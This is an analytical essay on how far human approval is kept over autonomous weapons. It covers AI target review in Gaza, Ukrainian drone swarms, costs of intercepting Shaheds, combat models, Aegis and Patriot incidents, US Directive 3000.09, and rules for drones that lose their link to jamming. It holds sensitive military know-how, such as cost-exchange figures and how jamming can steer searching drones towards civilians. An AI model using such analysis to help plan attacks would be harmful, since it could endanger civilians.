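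More time for review might not have been enough. As the Cipher Brief article points out, a reviewer who repeats all the software's work removes most of the reason for using it, and one who doesn't can only check that the target looks roughly like the usual kind. That check catches some obvious mistakes, but it can't catch a plausible one, such as confusing a man with a fighter who has the same name.

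Better software can make the reviewer less attentive. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites an estimate by Jessica Dorsey, a professor at Utrecht University, that only about 90 per cent of the targets that AI identified in Gaza were legitimate. At that rate, a reviewer who approved every target would be right nine times in ten and would have little sense of doing the job badly. If the software were right 99 per cent of the time, a reviewer checking 30 targets an hour would see a mistake about once every three hours, but 12,000 targets a week would still include 120 mistakes.

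Institutions add to the problem. Reviewers can approve a target with one click, which pleases a commander who wants strikes, but they have to explain a refusal. Küsters and Conradie blame such incentives more than the technology, and note that Israel and the United States both formally require a person to approve each target. A force could check for the problem by measuring how often its reviewers approve targets. If they approve nearly everything, human control is slowing the force down while providing little protection.

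### One operator, several drones

One person can control several drones in battle, but this is still limited. The best-documented system comes from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company whose software lets drones share information and divide up a task. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that one officer's unit had used it in more than 100 operations by 2025. A common arrangement was to send one reconnaissance drone and two attack drones against a Russian trench.

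The software cut the number of people needed for such a mission from nine to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. That is still three people for three drones. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) quotes the company's head, Serhii Kupriienko, as saying that one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones, but that the numbers were lower in practice. The main limit was the ground team that has to prepare each drone.

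Drone numbers have risen since. Kupriienko told Kryzhanivska (*Drone warfare in Ukraine*, 2026) that Swarmer had spent the previous six or seven months preparing its software for groups of ten or more FPV drones. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has one pilot run a raid by five bombers to save manpower.

| Setting | Drones per operator | Source |
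|---|---|---|
| Simulators, operator approves mission decisions | 4–5 | Cummings, Bruni and colleagues |
| Simulators, more automation | 8–12 | Cummings, Bruni and colleagues |
| Simulated building inspection | 5–10 | Xu and colleagues |
| Swarmer missions in combat, 2025 | usually 3, at most 8 | Ukrainska Pravda |
| Lasar's Group bombers, 2026 | 5 | Mukhina |
| Swarmer tests, 2025 | 25 | Ukrainska Pravda |
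| What is now technically possible | 100 | RUSI |

Tollast contrasts the 100 drones a person can control today with a 2007 study's prediction of no more than five. The two numbers probably measure different things. An operator can send 100 drones along planned routes with one command, but can't judge 100 separate targets that way. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that sharing a command among many robots raises the number the formula gives.

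The number of targets and how close together they appear therefore limit a person who approves each strike. Three drones attacking one trench need one decision. Twenty drones sent to one ammunition depot may also need only one, and the operator can take an hour to make it before launch. Twenty drones hunting separate lorries need twenty decisions. An army can use many more drones in the first two kinds of attack and still keep full human approval.

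Sources disagree about how common drone swarms are. Swarmer claims more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, while Tollast says that armies have not used swarms on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. Tollast counts a group of drones as a swarm only if it reacts to new situations by itself, and Swarmer's total may include much simpler missions. Kupriienko also accepts that such cooperation between drones is not yet widespread. Cost may be one reason, since Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that swarm drones are more expensive than ordinary ones. At one stage they also overloaded their own network by exchanging too much information.

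The decisions left to the operator seem to be changing as the groups grow. In an earlier interview with Mind.ua, *Lords of the Swarm*, the company said its software suggested how to reach a target and a person made the final decision to strike. Drake likewise describes an operator who sets objectives and limits, leaves the flying to software and authorises each attack.

By 2026 Kupriienko was describing a different arrangement, in which ten drones receive an area and a list of priority targets, such as tanks and jammers, and then find and strike them. The person who assigns the task is responsible for making sure no civilians are in the area. Kupriienko compares this to a NATO "kill box", or to firing rocket artillery, and says human intervention becomes impossible once a swarm is in action.

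The comparison with artillery is partly fair. A gunner firing into a wood doesn't approve each shell's victim either, and a drone that recognises tanks may well hit fewer bystanders than a salvo of rockets. But rockets land within a minute or two of the order, while drones can keep searching for much longer. Someone who checked the area before launch can't know who has entered it 20 minutes later. Under this arrangement, being responsible for a hundred drones takes one person almost no more work than being responsible for ten, because they no longer look at any of the targets.

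## Defending against mass drone attacks

An operator without time to check every lorry can let some go, but a crew defending a power station has less choice, because any attack drone it ignores may hit the station. Air defence is therefore where armed forces first stopped requiring a person to approve each strike, and some navies and armies did so decades before the war in Ukraine. The targets arrive fast and in large numbers, and they can cost far less than the missiles that stop them.

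### What it costs to stop a Shahed

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed, propeller-driven drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target. Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2. Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine's Drone War* (2026), a Hudson Institute report, puts the price of one Shahed at $20,000 to $30,000. Western missiles that can shoot it down cost from $450,000 for an IRIS-T to about $3.7 million for a PAC-3, the most advanced Patriot missile.

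Interceptor drones can be much cheaper than the drones they destroy. The British defence ministry told Breaking Defense in 2025 that Octopus, an interceptor developed by Britain and Ukraine, costs less than 10 per cent as much to produce as its targets. That implies a production cost below about $2,500.

| Weapon | Cost of one shot | Cost-exchange ratio against a $25,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 missile | $3.7 million | 148 |
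| IRIS-T missile | $450,000 | 18 |
| Octopus interceptor drone | under $2,500 | under 0.1 |

These ratios assume that every shot hits. If half the interceptor drones miss, the ratio doubles to 0.2. The defender still spends less than the attacker as long as more than one in ten interceptors hits.

Guns fire cheap ammunition but can take many people to operate. For a time, Ukraine relied on mobile teams with heavy machine guns and searchlights, who drove into the path of incoming drones. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* (2025) reports that these teams required about 50,000 people. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each person cost $1,000 a month and the teams shot down 2,000 drones a month, wages alone would come to $25,000 per drone shot down, about the cost of a Shahed itself. Russia also made the guns less useful by flying its drones above their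 reach, at up to 13,000 feet.

A $450,000 missile is worth firing at a drone that costs far less if it saves a $5 million transformer and nothing cheaper can reach the drone. But Ukraine also needs its best missiles against ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones can't stop.

Even a very high interception rate may not protect the defender from a large enough attack. RUSI describes how 75 Gerans attacked a Patriot battery one after another. Ukraine shot down 73 of them, or 97 per cent, but the other two damaged the battery. At the prices Kasapoğlu gives, the 75 drones cost about half as much as one PAC-3 interceptor.

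### Jet-powered drones

By the end of 2025, cheap interceptors and better detection had closed much of the cost gap. Kostiuk and colleagues describe the defence of Ukraine's rear areas as having moved from a severe financial imbalance to relative parity. Kossov (2026) reports in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that the overall interception rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March 2026.

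Russia then made its drones faster. It has launched thousands of jet-powered Geran-4s and Geran-5s since late summer (Fenbert, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 2026). They fly at up to 650 kilometres an hour (NV, *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*, 2026), compared with roughly 180 for propeller-driven drones. The interception rate for the jet-powered drones started low but has since risen, according to October totals (Armed Forces of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, 2026) and weekly figures (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026).

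| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | not given | Fenbert |
| October | 66% | 89% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% | Vivdych |
| Early December | at least 80% | 95–100% | Fenbert |

All these figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to sound reassuring, and the categories may not match exactly. But the officials probably would not have published the 55 per cent figure if they had only wanted to reassure people.

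In October, Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, or 75 per cent. Given the separate rates of 66 per cent for jets and 89 per cent for the others, about 60 per cent of the drones must have been jets. Those jets would account for more than four-fifths of the drones that got through.

Jet-powered drones have made the fight more expensive for both sides. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) points out that they lack the main advantage of the earlier Gerans, their low price. Shooting one down costs the defender between $2,000 and $4 million, according to a Ukrainian charity quoted in Mukhina's *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (2026). The charity argues that only cheap interceptor drones can keep air defence affordable. It has an interest in making this argument because it raises money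 for drones, but the cost figures support it.

Few interceptor drones are fast enough, however. Taradiuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine aims to produce up to 400 interceptor drones* that Ukraine was testing five high-speed types in October and planned to make up to 400 of them. If that was the whole first batch, it would cover about a tenth of the jets that Russia seems to have launched that month. A member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee told NV that such interceptors are possible to design but hard to mass-produce cheaply.

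For now, fighter pilots do much of the work of shooting down jet drones, the fastest drones in the war. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December that F-16s shoot down 40 per cent of them. The pilot decides on each shot, so one of Ukraine's most effective weapons against these drones still has human approval for every strike. The shortage Drapatyi described was of air-to-air missiles.

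### How much time a person has

Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut a mobile gun team's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Jet-powered drones are only three or four times as fast as the older ones, so the tenfold cut probably compares a good case against older drones with a bad case against jets. Still, six seconds is too short for a gunner to ask anyone for permission to fire.

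But those six seconds are the time for aiming. The decision to shoot can come much earlier, because Ukraine tracks incoming drones with a dense network of acoustic sensors, spotters and radars that feed a shared digital map. A propeller-driven drone takes 100 minutes to cross 300 kilometres of Ukraine, and a jet-powered one takes 28. Someone looking at the map can approve shooting down a particular drone long before it comes within range of the crew that will fire.

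Delay also matters less when defences have more distance to work with. During a 20-second approval, a propeller-driven drone flies 1 kilometre and a jet-powered one flies 3.6. RUSI explains that Ukraine thins out each salvo over hundreds of kilometres, so a crew that reacts too late usually has others behind it. For the last crew before the target, 3.6 kilometres may be the whole distance over which it can act. In a small country close to the launch sites, most crews would be in that position. RUSI says NATO may lack Ukraine's depth in places such as the Baltic states.

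### From money to crews

Replacing a $3.7 million missile with a $2,500 drone solves most of the money problem but requires many more people. Cheap interceptors have a short range, so the defender has to spread them along every route the attacker might take. RUSI warns that the attacker can fly around them if they are gathered in one place.

Suppose a crew flies its interceptors by hand, each flight takes ten minutes, and 50 drones pass through its sector in that time. The crew can attack one of them. If the operator only has to pick a drone on a screen and order the launch, which takes 20 seconds, the crew can send 30 interceptors in the same ten minutes, provided 30 are ready. If software also picked the targets, the crew could attack all 50.

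With these invented numbers, automating the flight lets one crew do 30 times as much, and automating the choice of target raises that by another two-thirds. The pattern is the same with FPV drones, where steering by hand limits a crew much more than choosing targets by hand.

Ukraine already has an interceptor that works in the first of these ways. In June 2026 Fedorov, as defence minister, announced that Ukraine was scaling up production of a system that had passed combat trials in the Kharkiv region. RBC-Ukraine reports that the operator watches the targets move in real time, chooses one and orders the strike. The system does the rest, guiding the interceptor to the Shahed, recognising it and homing in. Fedorov said that this automates 95 per cent of the process.

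### Does Octopus need approval?

Octopus is the usual example of a more autonomous interceptor. According to The Cipher Brief, it does not need human approval for each interception, which can save lives in a mass attack.

Official descriptions don't go that far. *Denys Shmyhal*, a Ukrainian Ministry of Defence statement named after the then minister, says that Octopus can operate at night, under jamming and at low altitude, but doesn't mention human approval. The Ukrainian General Staff says it has "automatic terminal guidance", according to UNN's *Ukraine scales production of Octopus-100 interceptor drones*. Fedorov also spoke of automatic guidance when Ukraine ordered 8,000 of the interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press' *"Octopus" interceptor goes to serial production*. RUSI, which describes the project in most detail, says that Octopus uses image recognition to guide itself in the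 terminal phase.

All of this fits a weapon that a person launches at a particular drone and that steers itself at the end of its flight, like an FPV drone with terminal guidance. The Cipher Brief article, an opinion piece, gives no source for its stronger claim. The claim could still be true, since officials may prefer not to advertise such a feature, and software that can home in on a Shahed could probably also pick one out. But on the public evidence, Octopus is a better example of terminal guidance than of supervised autonomy.

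The argument that requiring human approval leads to more deaths in a mass attack holds only if approval is what limits the defence. In late 2026, Ukrainian officials were blaming shortages of missiles and fast interceptors. The argument will be much stronger if those shortages end and drones still get through while operators work through a queue of targets awaiting approval.

### A layered defence in Lanchester's terms

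Two recent models help show when a delay would matter. In *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws*, Randow, Allaire and colleagues (2026) at the US Military Academy extend Lanchester's equations to a swarm that flies along a line towards a target. The defender has a fixed defence, such as guns, and a mobile defence of drones that chase the attackers.

Without the geography, the model reduces to two equations. Let X be the number of attackers left, Y the number of interceptors and S the strength of the fixed defence, which never suffers losses:

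dX/dt = −k₂XY − k₃XS

dY/dt = −αk₂XY

Here k₂ and k₃ are the effectiveness of the interceptors and the fixed defence, and α is the number of interceptors used up for each attacker they destroy. α is 0 for a reusable interceptor with endless ammunition, 1 for a drone that always destroys one attacker by ramming it, and 2 if it takes two such drones on average to destroy one attacker. The full model adds movement and a limited range, so each defence can fire only at attackers near it.

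Interceptors have a large advantage over fixed guns because they follow the swarm and keep shooting, whereas the guns can shoot only while it passes. When both defences were equally effective and the interceptors were reusable, the guns alone let about 55 per cent of the attackers through, the interceptors alone about 10 per cent, and the two together about 6 per cent.

Randow and colleagues vary where the interceptors meet the swarm, partly by making them start late, though they don't model human approval. When reusable interceptors met the swarm later, more attackers always survived. For single-use interceptors, a later meeting had mixed effects. Meeting the swarm early gave them more time but used them up sooner. When they met it after it had passed the guns, fewer attackers were left, and the interceptors lasted longer.

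A short wait for approval might therefore do little harm to a force with cheap single-use interceptors, if its guns fire first. This is probably too optimistic for jets, because the model's interceptors can fly as fast as the attackers, so one that starts late can still give chase. A real interceptor that is slower than a jet gets one chance, as the jet passes. Randow and colleagues stress that their results are illustrative and that they haven't fitted the model to combat data.

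### A critical range for defenders

Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, instead simulated every drone separately, ran the battle with many combinations of drone numbers and weapons, and looked for a simple formula that fitted the results. In the scenario closest to air defence, attackers try to fly around the defenders to reach a valuable target, and both sides shoot.

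The outcome depended on an "effective" number of attackers:

effective attackers = A × attackers × (attackers' rate of fire / defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

The defender needed about twice that many drones to win. The factor A depends on r, the defenders' weapons range divided by the attackers'. When r is above about 0.6, A is roughly 5e^(−1.8r). Below a critical range, A rises sharply, and the attacking swarm behaves as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. Clark and colleagues think this happens because the attackers steer around the defenders, out of reach of short-range weapons.

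They illustrate the formula with a choice between two defending drones, against 50 attackers with a rate of fire of 1 and a range of 6. Option A fires twice as fast as the attackers but has a range of only 4. Option B matches the attackers in both. They leave the calculation to the planner, but the formula gives about 99 of option A or 83 of option B, so B is the better buy unless it costs more than 1.2 times as much as A.

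The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many more drones defenders need if humans must approve their fire, although Clark and colleagues leave communication delays to future work. If approval halves the defenders' rate of fire, they need about 1.5 times as many drones (2^0.6). This is close to the 1.41 given by Lanchester's square law and well below the 2 given by his linear law.

Requiring approval adds more to the number of drones defenders need if it stops them from shooting until the attackers are closer, because the delay acts like a shorter range. Cutting option B's range from 6 to 4 raises the number needed by about 80 per cent. If the delay reduces the range below the critical value, no realistic number of extra drones can compensate. A force that wants to keep approval should therefore make sure its operators can decide while the target is still approaching.

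The exact numbers don't apply to Ukraine, because Shaheds mostly don't shoot at interceptors. The existence of a threshold is more likely to apply, since any interceptor with too short a reach will miss a target that flies around it.

Another simulation suggests a way to use fewer interceptors without changing human approval. In one example, where attackers scattered and defenders chased them, a standard method of assigning targets used all ten defenders, while a program that planned the best routes needed only five. A person can approve such a plan as a whole.

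### Approving a rule in advance

Warships faced the threat of mass attack long before Ukraine did. The US Navy built the Aegis combat system to defend ships against salvos of Soviet missiles, which could arrive faster than a crew could approve shots. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes how Aegis commanders deal with this problem.

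Before a threat appears, the crew writes rules that the Navy calls doctrine. Each rule identifies the objects it covers by features such as speed, height, direction and response to an electronic request for identification. It also sets how much of the engagement the system may carry out itself. Under the least automatic rules, people carry out each step. In the most automatic mode, called Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that fits the rule unless someone stops it. A captain can use different rules for different threats and activate the most automatic ones only when an attack seems likely.

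The human decision then covers a class of objects for a limited time. The crew can decide carefully because they do so in advance and can test the rules, but the decision also depends on them foreseeing what other objects might fit the description.

Keeping people in charge of each shot does not always prevent mistakes either. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire.

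### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot batteries that killed three British and American airmen during the invasion of Iraq show how rules set in advance can go wrong. On 23 March 2003, a battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. A British inquiry found that the criteria for this class were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado did not respond to the battery's request for identification, probably because of a fault. The battery's crew, who could not communicate fully with other units, fired in self-defence. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

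On 2 April another battery misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, a commander ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired because it was set to fire automatically. So no one decided to shoot, whereas in the first case a person had trusted a wrong classification.

In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, while Iraq fired only a few ballistic missiles. This created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone.

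Ukraine could repeat this mistake. Its F-16s hunt jet drones in the same airspace as its interceptors and missile batteries. Jet drones are closer in speed to aircraft than the old Shahed was, so an automatic rule that was safe against slow drones in 2025 might not be safe now.

### What carries over to attacks on people and vehicles

A system that defends a city can use much the same software as one that hunts lorries, and some of the methods work well for both. A commander can set limits before launch, as Carey recommends, and make the most automatic setting temporary.

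The reasons for accepting automatic fire against drones mostly don't apply to attacks on supply roads. Few harmless aircraft could be mistaken for a propeller-driven drone flying towards Kyiv at night, because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022. On a supply road, soldiers and civilians may drive the same model of van. Air defenders also protect a limited area and know what they have flying there, while an army has no record of who is using a road behind enemy lines.

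Mistakes in the air also do less harm. An interceptor that hits a decoy wastes a few thousand dollars, although debris can still hurt people on the ground, whereas a drone that hits the wrong van kills whoever is in it. Waiting is also riskier in air defence, because an incoming drone will strike within minutes if nobody stops it. A lorry that escapes today delivers its load, but the army may get another chance at it tomorrow.

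US policy draws a similar line by making special provision for supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against mass attack. The line is less clear when frontline troops use automatic weapons against incoming FPV drones. They have the same few seconds to react as a ship's crew, but civilians may be nearby and their own drones may be overhead. Even then, a weapon that shoots only at objects in flight is much easier to justify than one that also attacks the drones' pilots.

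## Deciding what a weapon does when it loses contact

The pilot of an attack drone can't switch it off once its link is jammed, whereas the crew of an automatic air defence weapon usually still can. What the drone does next depends on its fallback rule, the behaviour someone set before launch in case the link failed. Many drones have no deliberate rule. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, most uncrewed systems that lose their link crash or drift away.

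### Six fallback rules

The table lists the main options, from the least machine discretion to the most.

| Fallback rule | Human decision that still governs | What the force loses | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return or land | Nobody has approved a strike, so there is none | The target, and often the drone | An armed drone lands near people, or leads the enemy back to its crew |
| Wait for the link | The pilot's, once the link returns | Time and battery | The battery runs out, or the enemy shoots the drone down |
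| Disable itself | Nobody has approved a strike, so there is none | The target and the drone | The explosive stays live and somebody finds it |
| Finish the strike on the chosen target | The pilot's choice of that target | Targets the pilot hadn't yet chosen | The scene changes, or the drone drifts onto another object |
| Strike a permitted type of target inside a set area | The commander's choice of type, area and time | Targets of other types or outside the area | A civilian van matches the type, or the drone strays outside the area |
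| Search freely | The decision to launch | Few targets, but all say over where strikes fall | The drone attacks anything that resembles a target, including its own side's vehicles |

Under the first three rules, the weapon strikes nothing without a person's approval, and the differences between them are practical. A small attack drone rarely has enough battery to fly home, and jamming often blocks the satellite signals it would need to navigate. If it lands, the enemy may capture it intact. Waiting works best for a drone already parked beside a road, because it uses little power there.

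Crews can combine rules. A waiting drone will eventually run out of battery, so it needs a second rule, such as disabling itself after a minute. A drone with ordinary terminal guidance in effect finishes the strike if the pilot has locked on and abandons it if the pilot has not.

A rule that limits a drone to striking permitted types of target inside a set area works only if the drone can determine its position. In the Lieber Institute post, Carey points out that a drone's clock and motion sensors keep working under jamming, but its estimate of its position drifts. If the error grows by 2 per cent of the distance flown (an invented figure), a drone that has flown 10 kilometres could be 200 metres from its estimated position. To guarantee that it stays inside a square one kilometre on each side, it would have to keep its estimated position at least 200 metres from every edge, which leaves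 only 36 per cent of the square to search.

Russia's V2U, described earlier, probably comes closest to searching freely for targets. Even specialists use the term "full autonomy" inconsistently. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded full autonomy on board a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

### The American test for lost contact

The United States once had an explicit rule for this situation. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, set the rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was part of an uncrewed platform and its communications failed or deteriorated, it was not allowed to attack targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". It could therefore finish a strike that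 an operator had already chosen, but it could not attack other targets of a permitted type or search freely for targets to attack.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version of the directive, omits that sentence. The change attracted little attention. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, commented on the new text line by line without mentioning the omission.

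The directive's definitions still cover much of what was omitted, which makes the omission less important. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2023 version is the first to define such a group, which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. Scharre considers this definition the directive's most significant clarification.

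A drone designed to attack any tank of a certain model once jamming cuts its link therefore has an autonomous mode. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Such weapons are allowed with approval, as they were in 2012, when senior officials could also approve weapons that broke the rule on lost contact. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, stresses that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and gives unreliable communications as a reason to want such weapons.

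The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Scharre notes that since 2023 a single reviewing official has been able to request a waiver, whereas the old text appeared to require all of them to do so. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit its use of waivers. In a war of attrition, almost any new weapon could meet an urgent need, so waivers might become routine just when jamming made autonomy most attractive.

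A waiver doesn't remove the directive's other requirements. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes the 2012 version of this requirement as direct human control, in a policy that otherwise concentrates on design and testing. But a jammed drone can't get input from its operator, so it must end the attack once it exceeds those limits.

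The directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. A drone that a pilot controls over a fibre-optic cable until impact is probably exempt for the same reason.

### The exceptions for defence

The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. In 2012 the exemption covered weapons that defended staffed bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle one by one. A person had to supervise the weapon, and it could not select people as targets.

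The 2023 version still bans targeting people under this exemption, but it no longer requires the weapon to be at the base it protects, and it also allows the weapon to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre points out that under the old rule, people near the weapon could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Under the new one, operators may be able to reach it only through a communications link, which an enemy can jam.

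Under the directive's definitions, a supervised weapon must let its operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even when the system fails. The directive counts jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure. Together, these provisions imply that a weapon its operator can't stop under jamming doesn't qualify for the exemption. It would be safer to state this outright, as the 2012 version did for semi-autonomous weapons.

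### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive may soon change again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in late July, Tan (2026) argued that the definitions needed tightening. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no sign that a new text had been published. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public version, though the department may have issued a revision without releasing it.

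According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a 2026 defence bill in Congress would make some of the directive's testing rules law and require reports on incidents with autonomous weapons, but it doesn't specify what human judgment would involve. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons.

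The revision could usefully restore the 2012 sentence on lost contact, which stated directly what a drone may do under jamming. An engineer reading the 2023 text has to work this out from several definitions.

### What the enemy gains by jamming

A fallback rule also affects how much the enemy gains by jamming. Keeping the rule secret won't help for long, since the enemy can watch what jammed drones do.

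In an example with invented numbers, 100 drones attack 100 trucks worth $50,000 each. Without jamming, they destroy 60. The enemy can put a jammer on each truck, which breaks the link after the pilot has locked on, or jam farther out, which breaks it before the pilot has seen the truck. The table shows the result under three rules for what a drone does when it loses contact.

| Fallback rule | No jamming | Jammers on the trucks | Jamming farther out |
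|---|---|---|---|
| Always abort | 60 trucks destroyed, no wrong strikes | 0 trucks, no wrong strikes | 0 trucks, no wrong strikes |
| Finish the chosen strike, otherwise abort | 60 trucks, no wrong strikes | 55 trucks, 1 wrong strike | 0 trucks, no wrong strikes |
| Finish the chosen strike, otherwise search | 60 trucks, no wrong strikes | 55 trucks, 1 wrong strike | 35 trucks, 10 wrong strikes |

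If the drones always abort when they lose contact, a $5,000 jammer saves an average of $30,000 per attack and is worth fitting to every truck.

If the drones finish chosen strikes after losing contact, the same jammer saves the enemy only $2,500 per attack. It also has a 55 per cent chance of being on a truck that the drone destroys, which costs the enemy an average of $2,750 per attack. With these numbers, the enemy would do slightly better without the jammer.

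The enemy's best response is to jam farther out, before the pilot can lock on, as Russia was reportedly doing in 2024. The drones then destroy nothing under either rule, so the attacker has a strong reason to let them search for targets on their own.

Letting the drones search destroys 35 of the 60 trucks that jamming would otherwise save, but the enemy still has a reason to jam because it saves the other 25, worth $1.25 million. Searching also lets the enemy influence where the drones start choosing their own targets. By jamming beside a village, the enemy could make mistaken strikes more likely and then publicise them. Russia might lose little if Ukrainian drones hit civilians behind Russian lines, since many of them are Ukrainians living under occupation. Although this tactic is only a possibility and hasn't been documented, a force that lets its drones search has to trust its enemy not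 to try it.

### How quickly a decision goes out of date

When a weapon loses contact, the best compromise is to let it finish the strike its pilot chose. A person still picks the target, and a jammer at the target does little to stop the attack. The weakness is that the pilot's approval can become outdated during the rest of the flight.

Suppose a pilot locks on to a parked truck from 500 metres and immediately loses the link. At the 25 metres a second assumed earlier, the drone arrives 20 seconds later. Just after lock-on, a farmer steps out from behind a barn 30 metres from the truck and walks towards it at 1.4 metres a second. If the explosion endangers anyone within 15 metres, the farmer is in danger after 11 seconds and is 2 metres from the truck at impact. The pilot would have had about 9 seconds to see the farmer and turn the drone away if the link had worked. If the pilot had locked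 on from 250 metres, the drone would have struck while the farmer was still 16 metres away.

To be certain that nobody can walk or drive into danger after lock-on, the pilot needs to see that the ground is clear out to

clear radius = danger radius + speed of a passer-by × (lock-on distance / drone speed)

| Lock-on distance | Time to impact | Clear radius for someone walking | Clear radius for a car at 50 km/h |
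|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 12 seconds | 32 m | 182 m |
| 500 m | 20 seconds | 43 m | 293 m |
| 1 km | 40 seconds | 71 m | 571 m |
| 2 km | 80 seconds | 127 m | 1,126 m |

A pilot who locks on from farther away has to check more ground with a worse view of it. The pilot might be able to check 43 metres of open field with help from a reconnaissance drone overhead, but could hardly check 293 metres of road in every direction.

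Commanders who insisted on certainty would have to give up most strikes near roads, so in practice they accept some risk. If civilians enter the danger area at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* minutes of lock-on is

1 − e^(−t/10)

That gives about 3 per cent for a 20-second flight and 12 per cent for an 80-second one. To keep the chance below 1 per cent, the pilot would have to lock on within 6 seconds of impact, or 150 metres from the target. A portable jammer can reach that far, so on such a road the pilot would already have lost the link. Near the front, where a civilian might pass once in ten hours, the pilot could lock on up to six minutes before impact under the same 1 per cent limit, which is far longer than any flight in the table.

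How long a decision stays valid therefore depends on the location. Acting on a 20-second-old decision could be reckless beside a market but sound beside a trench. A force could set a separate time limit for each area, based on what it knows about civilian movement there.

### When the target moves

Supporters of this rule can fairly point out that people have never kept complete control of a weapon all the way to impact. A gunner can't recall a shell, and even a pilot with a working link watches slightly delayed video. The Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from an operator after launch, as semi-autonomous.

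The comparison with shells works well for a parked truck but less well for a moving one. A shell falls roughly where the gunner aimed it, while a guided drone follows its target. If the truck drives away at 50 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on from 500 metres behind needs 45 seconds to catch it. By then the truck has gone 625 metres and may be in a village that the pilot never looked at when choosing the target.

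A time limit would reduce this risk. If the drone had to break off 20 seconds after losing the link, it could catch that truck only from within about 220 metres. The force would lose some drones and let some trucks escape, mostly when the pilot's decision was least reliable.

Software could also turn the drone away when a person appears beside the target. The machine's only discretion would be to call off a strike that a person had approved. But current software can't reliably tell a farmer from a soldier, so the drone would also turn away from trucks with soldiers beside them, and the enemy could protect a truck with a few dummies. The feature would probably be most useful in areas where many civilians live, and a commander could switch it off elsewhere before launch.

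### Where the decision stops being human

The main threshold is between letting a drone finish a strike that a person chose and letting it strike any target of a permitted type. In the first case, a person has looked at a particular truck and decided to destroy it. In the second, a person has described the sort of truck the drone may destroy, and software decides whether a vehicle fits the description. The commander is still responsible for the type of target, the area and the time, but nobody has assessed that vehicle or the people around it.

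A drone doesn't cross this threshold just by losing contact, but it can cross it without anyone intending it to. If the truck disappears behind some trees and the software locks on to the next vehicle it detects, the drone has selected a new target. A rule for finishing strikes should therefore require the drone to break off the attack whenever it loses the original target.

The directive is more permissive here. It also treats a homing munition that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only chosen targets will be in view when its sensor switches on. This is reasonable for a group of warships far out at sea, but on a road with other traffic it comes close to letting the weapon choose its own target.

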